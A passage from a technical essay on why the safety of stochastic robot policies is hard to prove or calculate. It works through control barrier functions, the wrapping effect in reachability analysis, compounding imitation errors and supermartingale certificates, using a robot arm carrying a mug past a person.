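In continuous time, small random disturbances can act on the robot at every instant. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), by Andrew Clark, claimed an almost-sure guarantee for such systems. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Without noise, if the controller keeps the rate of change of h at or above −h, h shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ and never reaches zero. According to Clark's theorem, keeping the *expected* rate of change at or above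 −h was enough when there was noise.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that this theorem is false and cites five papers that had used its guarantee. The counterexample is Brownian motion, which is continuous random motion with no preferred direction and, in this case, no control. If h is the robot's remaining margin, its expected rate of change is 0, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But the margin will eventually become negative. If it starts at 8 cm and its change after one second has a standard deviation of 2 cm, it has about a 37% chance of reaching zero within 20 seconds.

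The original proof divided time into stretches in which h was alternately below and above a chosen level, and established the result one stretch at a time. This works only if the stretches cover all of time. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in every interval starting at that moment, however short. The crossing times in the proof therefore all coincide, so the stretches cover no time after the first crossing.

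A different kind of barrier function, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, does guarantee safety with probability 1, as So and colleagues also proved. But the push away from the edge must then grow without limit as the margin h approaches zero, which no motor can deliver. The push must also grow fast enough. In the example above, a push of 2/h centimetres per second is sufficient, while one that grows only like 1/√h leaves a positive probability of reaching the edge. The sufficient push is 20 cm per second at a margin of 1 mm and 20 metres per second at a hundredth of a millimetre.

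*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposed other conditions for almost-sure safety and a version that estimates the probability of staying safe. The goal of supermartingale methods is also a safety probability below 1, which is often achievable with ordinary motors.

### Making the policy deterministic

Fixing the random seed makes a flow policy deterministic, because every run then repeats the same sequence of noise vectors. Patil and colleagues use a simpler method, replacing every draw with the same constant vector. They try many vectors and keep the one with the highest average reward, leaving the network unchanged. This beat random sampling in 46 of 51 tasks and raised the success rate in simulation by up to 79 percentage points.

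Removing the randomness can therefore improve average performance. It also lets engineers replay a failure, because the same observations produce the same actions. But everything outside the policy remains as random as before, and the chosen vector may do worse in scenes outside the search, a risk that Patil and colleagues acknowledge.

The constant vector also makes failures repeatable, because if it leads to a bad movement in one scene, it will do so every time that scene occurs. The problem of the two routes can return too. Suppose the robot passes in front of the person when their chair is in one place and behind them when it is in another. If the policy responds continuously to what it observes, and the two kinds of route stay separate as someone slides the chair across, then for some chair position the robot will take a forbidden route between the two.

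Another option is to execute the average of many sampled actions. Pan and colleagues averaged 64 samples at each decision. On Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task, averaging succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary sampling and 78% with the noise set to zero. On two other tasks, averaging lowered the success rate by two percentage points. Averaging did little harm because the samples formed a single cluster. With the two mug routes, the average would send the arm into the person.

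Developers can also train a deterministic policy from the start. Across 28 benchmarks, Pan and colleagues found that these policies matched flow policies on most tasks but fell behind on a few that required high precision. A two-pass policy that used noise only during training closed most of this gap. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) reports a larger disadvantage on a box-closing task, where a deterministic policy did well under training conditions but handled changes to its surroundings much worse.

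### Limiting the noise and the disturbances

In the example with an 8 cm margin, a designer could cut off the normal distribution at 7 cm. If the errors don't accumulate from step to step, this noise can never cause a violation. Cutting off the noise that enters a flow policy is less effective, because the remaining noise still forms a connected region. If that region contains samples for both routes, Soh and Lim's theorem still applies.

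The program could restrict the actions instead, but it would then need a way to determine which actions are safe in each state. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) does this in simulated tasks where an agent has to reach a goal among obstacles in two or three dimensions. It obtains the safe actions from reachability analysis, which calculates where the system can go from each state. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that even when the safe set is known, it is not always easy to build a policy that stays inside it and takes little compute to sample from and evaluate. Finding the safe actions and building such a policy are both likely to be much harder for a seven-joint arm that detects a moving person with cameras.

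Disturbances from outside the policy need limits too. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a system can be certain to stay safe in special cases, such as when the effect of the noise is bounded. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) gives such a guarantee for a learned policy that chooses only the settings of a controller that follows a reference path. If the path changes smoothly enough and the equations of motion are correct, the tracking error stays within a fixed limit for every permitted choice, so safety doesn't depend on which one the policy picks.

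The drawback is that the robot must always allow for the worst disturbance within the limit, even if it almost never occurs. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* raises a similar objection, that such guarantees do not capture different levels of risk. The limit may also be wrong. If disturbances exceed it in one run in 100,000, the guarantee covers a run with probability 0.99999, so the claim about every run becomes probabilistic.

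### Staying where a safe action always exists

Even with bounded disturbances, a robot can satisfy its requirement at one moment and be unable to avoid violating it at the next. For example, an arm that is 11 cm from the person, moves towards them at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 5 cm to stop, so it will end up 6 cm away.

Engineers therefore try to keep the robot in a control-invariant set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as a set of safe states in which some control policy can keep the system indefinitely. If the person sits still, one such set contains all states in which the distance is at least 10 cm plus the arm's braking distance. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) uses a version for bounded disturbances, in which every state has an action that keeps the next state in the set under any disturbance within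 the bounds.

A run-time filter can provide a guarantee for every trajectory, without any analysis of the large network, by replacing actions that would take the robot out of an invariant set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the proof concerns only a simple backup controller and the uncertainty about the robot's motion. But the method assumes someone has already supplied this controller and its invariant set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* notes that the largest such set is difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with limited control inputs, which include robot arms.

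If the person can move freely, the 10 cm requirement has no invariant set, because they can walk up to an arm that is standing still. The designer has to change the requirement, for example by requiring the arm to be at rest whenever someone is within 10 cm. If people approach at up to one metre per second, an arm moving at half a metre per second must start braking at 35 cm: the 10 cm limit, 5 cm to stop, and 20 cm that the person covers while the arm stops. On the route that passes 30 cm in front of the person, the arm would have to slow down to about 0.41 metres per second, and further if its sensors react late. The new requirement would still allow the person to walk into a motionless mug of hot water.

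## Why can the distribution of trajectories not be calculated?

For most robots, the best guarantee engineers can give is a satisfaction probability below 1. This probability has an exact mathematical definition, but to calculate it, they would need to know how likely the robot is to follow each possible trajectory.

### The satisfaction probability as an integral

The probability density of a complete trajectory is a product, because chance enters the run at each step. In the mug example, let k number the 20 draws of a run from 0 to 19. Let sₖ be the state at draw k (including the motion since the previous draw), oₖ the observation and aₖ the action chunk. Then

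p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × the product over all k of p(oₖ | sₖ) × π(aₖ | oₖ) × p(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)

Here p(s₀) describes the starting scene, p(oₖ | sₖ) the cameras and other sensors, and π(aₖ | oₖ) the policy. The last term, p(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ), describes the dynamics, meaning how the arm, the mug and the person move until the next draw. The satisfaction probability of a formula φ is

P(φ) = ∫ 1_φ(trajectory) × p(trajectory) d(trajectory)

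where 1_φ equals 1 if the trajectory satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't.

If every term were a small table of numbers, a computer could evaluate this expression exactly, as probabilistic model checkers do for small discrete systems. For a robot that uses cameras and a large network, some terms have no usable formula, and combining the others would take too much computation.

### A policy that can be sampled but not written down

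A policy that adds normal noise to a computed action has a simple density, the familiar bell curve. A flow policy defines its density only implicitly, through a procedure for drawing actions. Let G be the function that turns noise x into an action chunk a, given an observation o. If G is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives

π(a | o) = q(x) / |det ∂G/∂x|, where a = G(x, o)

and q is the normal density of the noise. The determinant measures how much G stretches a small volume around x, and more stretching means a lower density. In the earlier example with two mug routes, one unit of noise shifted the route by up to 300 cm. The normal density is about 0.4 at its centre, so the density of routes close to the person is at least 0.4/300, or 0.0013 per centimetre. Over the forbidden band of 60 cm, this adds up to the 8% given there.

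A chunk in the mug example has 160 numbers rather than one, so the derivative ∂G/∂x is a 160 × 160 matrix. With five passes through the network, the determinant of this matrix is the product of five determinants, det(I + Jᵢ/5), where Jᵢ is the derivative of the predicted direction with respect to the chunk at pass i. Computing each Jᵢ exactly takes about 160 differentiations of the network, so computing the density of one chunk takes about 800. Faster methods estimate the determinant from random projections, with some error. If the policy did not draw the chunk itself, the program must first find the noise that would have produced it.

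The distribution can be even harder to calculate for diffusion policies. In the usual sampler, given in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023), each pass shifts the chunk according to the network's output and then adds fresh normal noise. Many different sequences of intermediate chunks can lead to the same final chunk, so its density is an integral over all those sequences. With ten passes and 160 numbers per chunk, that integral has 1,600 dimensions.

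Evaluating many such densities would not give the satisfaction probability, even though a large data centre could do it. Each density measures how likely an action is in response to one observation, not whether the action leads to a violation. The action also affects the next observation, so the program would need the policy's density for every image that could follow, and then for every image that could follow those.

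The calculation can avoid the policy's density by integrating over the noise, whose distribution the designers chose, instead of over the actions. But the set of noise samples for which the run satisfies the requirement has no formula, because checking a sample means running the policy and simulating the room. A run uses 3,200 random numbers, so a grid with only two values for each would require 2³²⁰⁰ simulated runs, a number with 964 digits. Random sampling needs far fewer runs, but it gives a statistical estimate instead of a calculated value.

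### From the state of a room to the pixels of a camera

The observation term p(o | s) is the probability of each possible camera image, given the state of the room. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and switching on a lamp changes nearly all of them. A formula for the image would therefore need a state that includes the lamp, the wallpaper, the person's sweater and the dust on the lens. Graphics software can compute an image from such a description, but nobody has one for the rooms where a household robot will work, let alone a probability distribution over those rooms.

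Researchers who verify camera-based controllers sometimes replace the camera with a learned image generator. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a test problem of this kind, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and the steering network together form a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

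This makes a proof feasible, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. Two numbers have to account for all variation in weather, light and markings. If a real camera records a puddle reflecting the sky, and no setting of the two numbers produces such an image, the proof doesn't apply to that image.

### Contact and friction

Engineers have good equations for an arm moving freely through the air, but contact is harder to model because a tiny difference in position can change the outcome completely. If the hand releases the mug partly over the edge of a flat tray, the mug stays upright when its centre of mass is just inside the edge and falls when it is just outside. The final state is a discontinuous function of the hand's position, so methods that interpolate between nearby trajectories give wrong answers near the jump.

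Friction produces similar thresholds. Suppose two fingers hold a 400 g mug, each pressing with 5 newtons. The mug's weight is about 3.9 newtons, so it stays in the grip only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.39. A dry mug may be above this value and a wet one below it. To calculate the probability of a drop, an engineer would need the distribution of this coefficient across mugs, grippers and kitchens.

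Existing verification methods mostly avoid the problem. Manganaris and colleagues find that methods which track sets of states rely on highly accurate, deterministic models. Researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods only in small simulated settings, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The same is true of the annual competition for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for 12 test problems, all of which come with equations of motion. One involves a cart on a frictionless surface, another a pendulum with its friction coefficient set to zero, and none requires a robot to grasp anything.

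### Memory enlarges the state

When the future depends only on the present state, a program can start at the end of the run and work backwards, calculating each state's satisfaction probability from those of the states that may follow. The work then grows with the number of states instead of the number of trajectories.

Action chunks interfere with this shortcut because the arm's next movement depends on a chunk that the policy generated up to a second earlier. To restore the shortcut, the state must include the actions not yet executed, which in the mug example can be ten steps of eight numbers each. It must also include any past images the policy uses. Block and colleagues explain why this memory is useful. People who steer around an obstacle commit to the left or the right, so their present action depends on earlier ones, and a policy without memory may switch back and forth.

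The positions and speeds of seven joints make 14 numbers. A grid with ten values for each has 10¹⁴ cells, even without the mug or the person. Adding 80 numbers for the waiting actions raises this to 10⁹⁴. Manganaris and colleagues describe the same growth in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the states from which a controller can avoid an unsafe set despite the worst disturbance. Its standard version uses a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers have replaced the grid with neural networks, which scale better but give only an approximate answer.

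### Checking a network on a whole set of inputs

When a probability is too hard to calculate, it may still be possible to bound it. Neural network verification can help by proving that a network's output has a property for every input in a given set. For a network that steers a car, the set might contain all positions within 10 cm of the lane's centre, and the property might be that the steering angle never exceeds five degrees. A verification tool may find a proof or a counterexample, or it may run out of time.

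Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But 50 units have 2⁵⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about a quadrillion. Sasaki and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether any input makes such a network violate a requirement is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponentially long in the worst case. Many practical networks are much easier to check than the worst case, so verification tools are still useful.

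Fast tools compute bounds on the units layer by layer, and these bounds are valid but can be loose. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) for an x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. A tool that bounds each unit separately puts both between 0 and 1, so its bounds on the difference are −1 and 1. Better tools track how each unit depends on the input, and split the input set when the bounds are still too loose.

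Seven tools were ranked in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report, with one called α,β-CROWN in first place. The 25 sets of test problems varied widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |
| Generator of driving scenes, with a network that checks them | up to 68 million | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
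| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 |

These are the sizes of the problems, which the tools did not necessarily solve. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a large network with five varying inputs can be easier to verify than a small one with thousands of varying inputs. In some VGG-16 problems, for example, only one pixel can change.

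The transformer row is the most relevant to robotics because most VLAs are based on transformers. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The task was to show that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 cannot alter the classification of a small image. π0.7 has five billion parameters, about 66,000 times as many as the larger of the two. OpenVLA has seven billion and, according to Grover and colleagues, needs about 14 GB of memory to run at 16-bit precision. On the VNN-COMP website, the programme for a January 2026 tutorial lists VLAs among the applications that motivate the field, but the 2025 competition problems did not include one. The site also announced another competition for July 2026.

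An engineer could find a lower bound on the satisfaction probability by choosing a region of noise samples, proving that every sample in it leads to a safe run, and calculating the region's probability from the known noise distribution. For example, all 3,200 random numbers in a mug run lie between −5 and 5 with probability at least 0.998. If the starting scene and everything else outside the policy were fixed, a proof for this whole region would show that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.998.

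If a policy uses both routes around the person and Soh and Lim's conditions hold, no such proof exists, because the region also contains samples that produce forbidden routes. The engineer would have to divide the region into smaller ones, verify as many as possible and add up the probabilities of the verified ones. Halving the range of each number in a single draw already produces 2¹⁶⁰ regions, or about 10⁴⁸.

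### How a millimetre becomes 17 metres

The policy acts many times in a run, so verification must also follow the effects of its actions. Reachability analysis does this by tracking the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. The exact set usually has a complicated shape, so the analysis encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. If the box never touches the unsafe region, the system is safe. If the box does touch it, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach.

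The excess can grow at every step. Take a square of possible positions, 1 mm wide, that the motion rotates by 3 degrees per step without stretching it. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is about 5% wider than the square. At the next step the program rotates this larger box and encloses it in another. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. After n steps, the width is

1 mm × 1.05ⁿ

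or about 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. The true square is still 1 mm wide. If the planned path leaves 8 cm to spare on each side, a box centred on it becomes too wide a little over halfway through the mug run, and the proof fails although the arm never comes close to a violation.

Small improvements in precision therefore make a large difference. If the box grew by 1% per step, it would be only 7 mm wide at the end. If the controller shrinks every deviation by 10% per step, the box still shrinks by about 5% per step despite a 5% excess. Tools also improve precision by using more flexible shapes than boxes, dividing the starting set into parts, or bounding several steps together. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) explains that bounding several steps at once gives tighter sets but takes more computation.

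The 2026 competition results show how much depends on these choices. One problem was to prove that a simulated quadrotor reaches a target height and stays there from every starting position and speed in a given set. The tool CORA proved it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, and so a trillion times smaller in volume.

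No tool solved the competition's spacecraft docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". They attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, since the dynamics and controller are fairly simple. They suspect that frequent control steps loosened the bounds in another problem, where a cart balances a pole. No controller in the competition had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The tools solved almost the same set of problems as in 2025.

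Training can make a controller easier to verify. On a navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. It is unclear whether such training would also help with a VLA. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for verifying neural controllers at a few hundred neurons, compared with the millions in generative motion planners, and they verify a small tracking controller instead of the planner. Manganaris and colleagues write that transformers and diffusion models are often opaque to current verification tools, although work on verifying them has begun.

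### When the robot's own errors grow

In the rotating square, only the program's bounds grow, but a robot's actual errors can grow too. A policy trained on demonstrations makes a small mistake, which takes it to a state the demonstrators rarely visited, where it makes a larger one. Researchers call these compounding errors. If engineers could prove a limit on them, they could infer the robot's behavior from the demonstrators' behavior without evaluating the integral.

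Block and colleagues prove such a limit for policies that imitate with generative models. They assume that a low-level controller stabilises the motion around each demonstration. In their main version, the policy outputs a planned action ū, a planned state x̄ and a correction matrix K, and the robot executes

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

so it corrects its course when its state x departs from the plan. The correction must be strong enough that nearby trajectories converge and that small disturbances have small effects. The method also adds noise to the training data and again during execution, which smooths the switch between different strategies. Many robots already have low-level controllers that play a similar role, because the policy commands a position and a feedback controller moves the arm there.

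Informally, the theorem says that the probability of the robot differing from the demonstrator by at least ε is at most a constant times

Hε + (1/ε²) × the sum of the imitation errors over all chunks

where H is the number of chunks. The imitation error is the average distance by which one would have to shift the policy's action distribution to turn it into the demonstrator's. The bound grows polynomially with the length of the task, so under these conditions errors do not explode.

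The theorem helps explain why imitation works, but it is far from a usable certificate. Suppose the constant is 1 and we want a bound of 0.001 for 20 chunks, with half from each term. Then ε has to be 0.000025, and the imitation errors have to add up to less than a trillionth, in whatever units the distances use. Nobody can measure an error that small from demonstrations. The main guarantee also compares the two distributions at each time step separately, whereas the mug requirement concerns the whole run. The theorem also assumes smooth dynamics, which rules out the jumps at contact.

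Without such stabilising controllers, imitation can fail badly even on stable systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which the effects of disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the system runs on its own and when the demonstrator controls it. It constructs a family of such tasks, with smooth and deterministic demonstrators, in which any smooth imitator's execution error exceeds the error that the best learning method could achieve on the demonstrator's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result covers deterministic imitators and those that add noise independent of the state.

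The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator would destabilise the other's system, and the data are not enough to tell which system the robot is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not reproduce the demonstrations. Any smooth policy the learner chooses destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors grow exponentially.

This bound describes the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify ways to avoid it. Policies can do so if they output action chunks, or if their randomness depends on the state in a complex way, as in diffusion policies. In simulations of one difficult system, a diffusion policy had smaller errors than a simple network, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced them further. But random actions, and no actions at all, eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because the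 system is stable when left alone. Plain imitation also works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the intended path. When the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Block and colleagues assume that someone can supply stabilising controllers along the demonstrations, which usually requires a model of the dynamics or a robot that already has such controllers. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, and they note that the exponential bound depends on this assumption. One therefore can't infer much about the distribution of trajectories from a low error on recorded demonstrations without also knowing how the robot and its surroundings respond to mistakes.

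### What more computing power would and would not change

An engineer with unlimited computing power and a simulator containing the policy, the mug and the room could evaluate the integral for every noise sample and keep every image in the state. The engineer could also divide the sets finely enough that loose bounds would no longer matter. These obstacles arise from the amount of computation required, since the functions involved are already available in full. Faster computers alone will not remove them soon, because the computation that exact methods need grows exponentially. Better algorithms and networks designed for verification may help more.

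Even with unlimited computing power, the result would still be the satisfaction probability in the simulator, because we lack models of the distribution of friction in real kitchens, the link between a real room and its camera images, and the probability that the person leans forward. Manganaris and colleagues expect verification to rely increasingly on probabilistic models that robots learn or refine during use. Such a model could supply the missing dynamics term, but it would add another large network to the calculation, and someone would have to establish how far its predictions differ from the mug's real behavior.

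## Can a mathematical proof bound the probability of a violation?

For some systems, a proof can bound the probability of a violation without requiring the distribution of trajectories. The proof uses a certificate, which here means a function that assigns a number to every state. A program checks the certificate by computing one step ahead from each state, so it doesn't have to follow every way a run could unfold. It is hard to find such a function and to check it at every state.

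### A gambler who cannot borrow

Suppose a gambler starts with €1, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. The chance of ever holding €1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, whichever games the gambler picks. If the gambler stops on reaching €1,000, the expected final wealth is still at most €1, and a chance above 1 in 1,000 of ending with €1,000 would push it higher than that.

The gambler's wealth is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The same argument works for any supermartingale X that is never negative, and for any level λ:

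P(X ever reaches λ) ≤ E[X₀] / λ

The proof stops the process when it first reaches λ. The stopped process doesn't rise in expectation either, so its average stays at or below E[X₀]. Runs that reached λ contribute at least λ × P(X ever reaches λ) to that average, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so P(X ever reaches λ) is at most E[X₀]/λ. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, calls this Ville's inequality and credits Prajna and colleagues with the first safety proofs of this kind for systems with continuous random disturbances.

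To use the inequality for a robot, we need a function V of the state that behaves like the gambler's wealth. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, list four conditions under which V proves that the robot stays safe with probability at least p:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
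- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

For p = 0.999, V must be at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, so a run that becomes unsafe is like a gambler turning €1 into €1,000.

These conditions cover runs of any length, but unbounded noise eventually pushes the arm out of any corridor, and then no such V exists for any p above zero. The usual remedy is to let V rise by up to c per step in expectation and to cover only N steps. The sum V(xₖ) + c(N − k), which includes the rise still allowed after step k, is then a supermartingale. If V is at least λ in every unsafe state,

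P(violation within N steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + cN) / λ

### Four bounds for the same arm

Consider the route that passes 30 cm in front of the person, which leaves 20 cm to spare. Let x be the arm's sideways deviation from this route in decimetres, and count any deviation of 2 or more, in either direction, as a violation. Suppose the controller halves the deviation at each step and normally distributed noise w with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added:

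x′ = 0.5x + w

The arm starts at x = 0 and the run has 200 steps. With V(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, which exceeds the present value by at most 0.01. V starts at 0, its expected increases total at most 200 × 0.01 = 2, and it equals 4 at the edge of the safe region. The probability of a violation is therefore at most 2/4 = 0.5.

The true probability of a violation is below 10⁻⁶⁴. The deviation settles into a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.115, so a violation lies more than 17 standard deviations from the mean.

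An exponential function gives a much better bound. For V(x) = exp(30x²), the expected next value is about 1.58 × exp(18.75x²), which exceeds the current value by at most 0.58, at x = 0. The expected value of V starts at 1 and can rise by at most about 116, while V at the edge is e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵². The table compares these two functions with two milder exponentials.

| V(x) | Start | Allowed rise in 200 steps | Value at the edge | Bound on violation |
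|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| exp(x²) | 1 | 2.0 | 55 | 0.06 |
| exp(10x²) | 1 | 24 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| exp(30x²) | 1 | 116 | 1.3 × 10⁵² | 9 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

The bound from x² is weak because it uses only the mean and standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the noise were zero at most steps but, with probability 0.0025 per step, jumped by 2 in one direction or the other. It would have the same standard deviation, and the probability of a violation within 200 steps would be 39%. A bound that holds for every noise distribution with this mean and standard deviation therefore can't be much lower than 0.5.

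The exponential functions also rely on the normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. If the real noise occasionally jumps, a bound of 10⁻⁵⁰ is wrong. The function can't be made arbitrarily steep, because the expected next value is infinite if the 30 is replaced by 50 or more.

### Adding the requirement to arrive

A reach-avoid certificate also proves that the robot reaches its goal. Chatterjee and colleagues keep the first three conditions and strengthen the fourth. Until the robot reaches the goal, V must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount ε per step wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p).

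V is never negative, so it can't keep falling by ε forever. With probability 1, the run therefore reaches either the goal or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). By the maximal inequality, the probability of reaching such a state is at most 1 − p, so the robot reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A counter starts at 10. At each step it goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and it stops if it reaches 0. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.67.

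The certificate consists of two functions. The first shows that the counter has at most about a 0.38 probability of reaching 50 before 0. The second, 50 minus the counter, falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the counter can't stay between 0 and 50 forever. Together they prove that the counter reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62. Replacing 50 with 100 raises this bound to 0.66. The paper also proves that, for a large class of long-run requirements, there is always a region of states that gives a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability.

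The mug has to be on the tray by second 20, but a reach-avoid certificate doesn't include a deadline. It bounds the expected number of steps by V(x₀)/ε, which gives only a weak limit on the probability of arriving late. If the bound is 150 steps, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the arm misses a 200-step deadline with probability at most 0.75. To prove a stronger guarantee, the designer can add the elapsed time to the state and count running out of time as a violation.

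### Training a certificate and checking it

For most robots, nobody can write down a good V by hand. An older method, sum-of-squares programming, uses convex optimisation to search for polynomial certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues note that it requires polynomial equations of motion and doesn't scale well with the number of state variables. In the framework they describe, V is a neural network, and two programs run alternately.

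The learner trains V, and optionally the policy, on a set of sample states until V appears to meet the conditions. The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds states where they fail, the learner adds these to its training set and retrains. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violations, but it may run forever, in which case we learn nothing about whether the robot is safe.

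The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid and uses Lipschitz constants for the states in between. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_V be the constant for V and L the constant for one control step, including the policy. If every state lies within distance h of a grid point, then moving from that grid point to the state changes V by at most L_V h and its expected next value by at most L_V L h. The required decrease therefore holds everywhere if, at every grid point,

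E[V(next state)] ≤ V(state) − ε − L_V (1 + L) h

No general formula is known for the expected output of a neural network under random noise, so the verifier bounds this expected value too. It can divide the range of the noise into cells, bound V on each cell with interval arithmetic, and average the bounds, weighting each by its cell's probability.

The amount of computation depends on the number of grid points. Suppose L_V is 20, L is 0.5 and the margin is 0.03 at every grid point. Then h can be at most 0.001, so covering deviations between −2 and 2 takes 2,000 grid points. With the same spacing, covering the 14 positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm would take about 10⁴⁶ points.

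A high probability target makes this worse. V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe ones. If the two sets of states are 2 units apart, L_V is at least about 500 for p = 0.999 and 500,000 for p = 0.999999. The natural logarithm of V needs to rise only from 0 to about 6.9 in the first case and 13.8 in the second. In the logarithmic certificates developed by Badings and co-authors, the network therefore represents the logarithm of V, which can have a much smaller Lipschitz constant.

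A finished certificate is useful even if nobody trusts the program that found it, because anyone with the equations of motion and the two networks can repeat the verifier's check. They don't need to know how the learner trained the networks.

### From two dimensions to five

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous motion with random disturbances. The program divides the state space into cells and computes the worst possible breach of the certificate's conditions in each cell. Training aims to reduce the sum of these breaches to zero. When the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere and no separate verifier is needed.

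| System | State variables | Trained | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | certificate | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | certificate | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | certificate | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | certificate | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | certificate | 342,208 | 32 hours |
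| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | certificate and controller | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | certificate and controller | 167,411 | 23 hours |

Geometric Brownian motion is a simple random process whose noise depends on the state, and it extends to any number of dimensions. The target reach-avoid probability was 0.95 in every case. In simulation, the systems with jointly trained controllers succeeded in every run, so their true probabilities may well be above 0.95. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory on the three-dimensional case.

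These are real advances, but going from four dimensions to five multiplied the computing time by 27. If each further dimension increased the time by the same factor, 14 dimensions would take about 27 billion years on the same desktop processor.

Kong and colleagues also offer a faster method that replaces the cells with random samples. It adjusts only the last layer of a pre-trained certificate so that the conditions hold at up to a million sampled states. This adjustment was necessary because every pre-trained certificate violated a condition at one or more samples. For a ten-dimensional system, the method took 94 seconds and gave a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994.

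The 0.999994 probability is proved only if the conditions hold throughout the state space. With near-certain confidence, they hold everywhere except in a region that makes up at most 0.013% of that space. This region is very small by volume, as Kong and colleagues say. But in ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the total volume is 41% as wide as the whole space in every direction, so a run could easily pass through it.

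### More specifications, and certificates from reinforcement learning

Some requirements have no final deadline. For example, whenever someone asks for a drink, the robot must eventually bring one. Computer scientists call a large class of such requirements ω-regular. To certify one, they combine the robot's state with the state of a small automaton that records which requests are still open.

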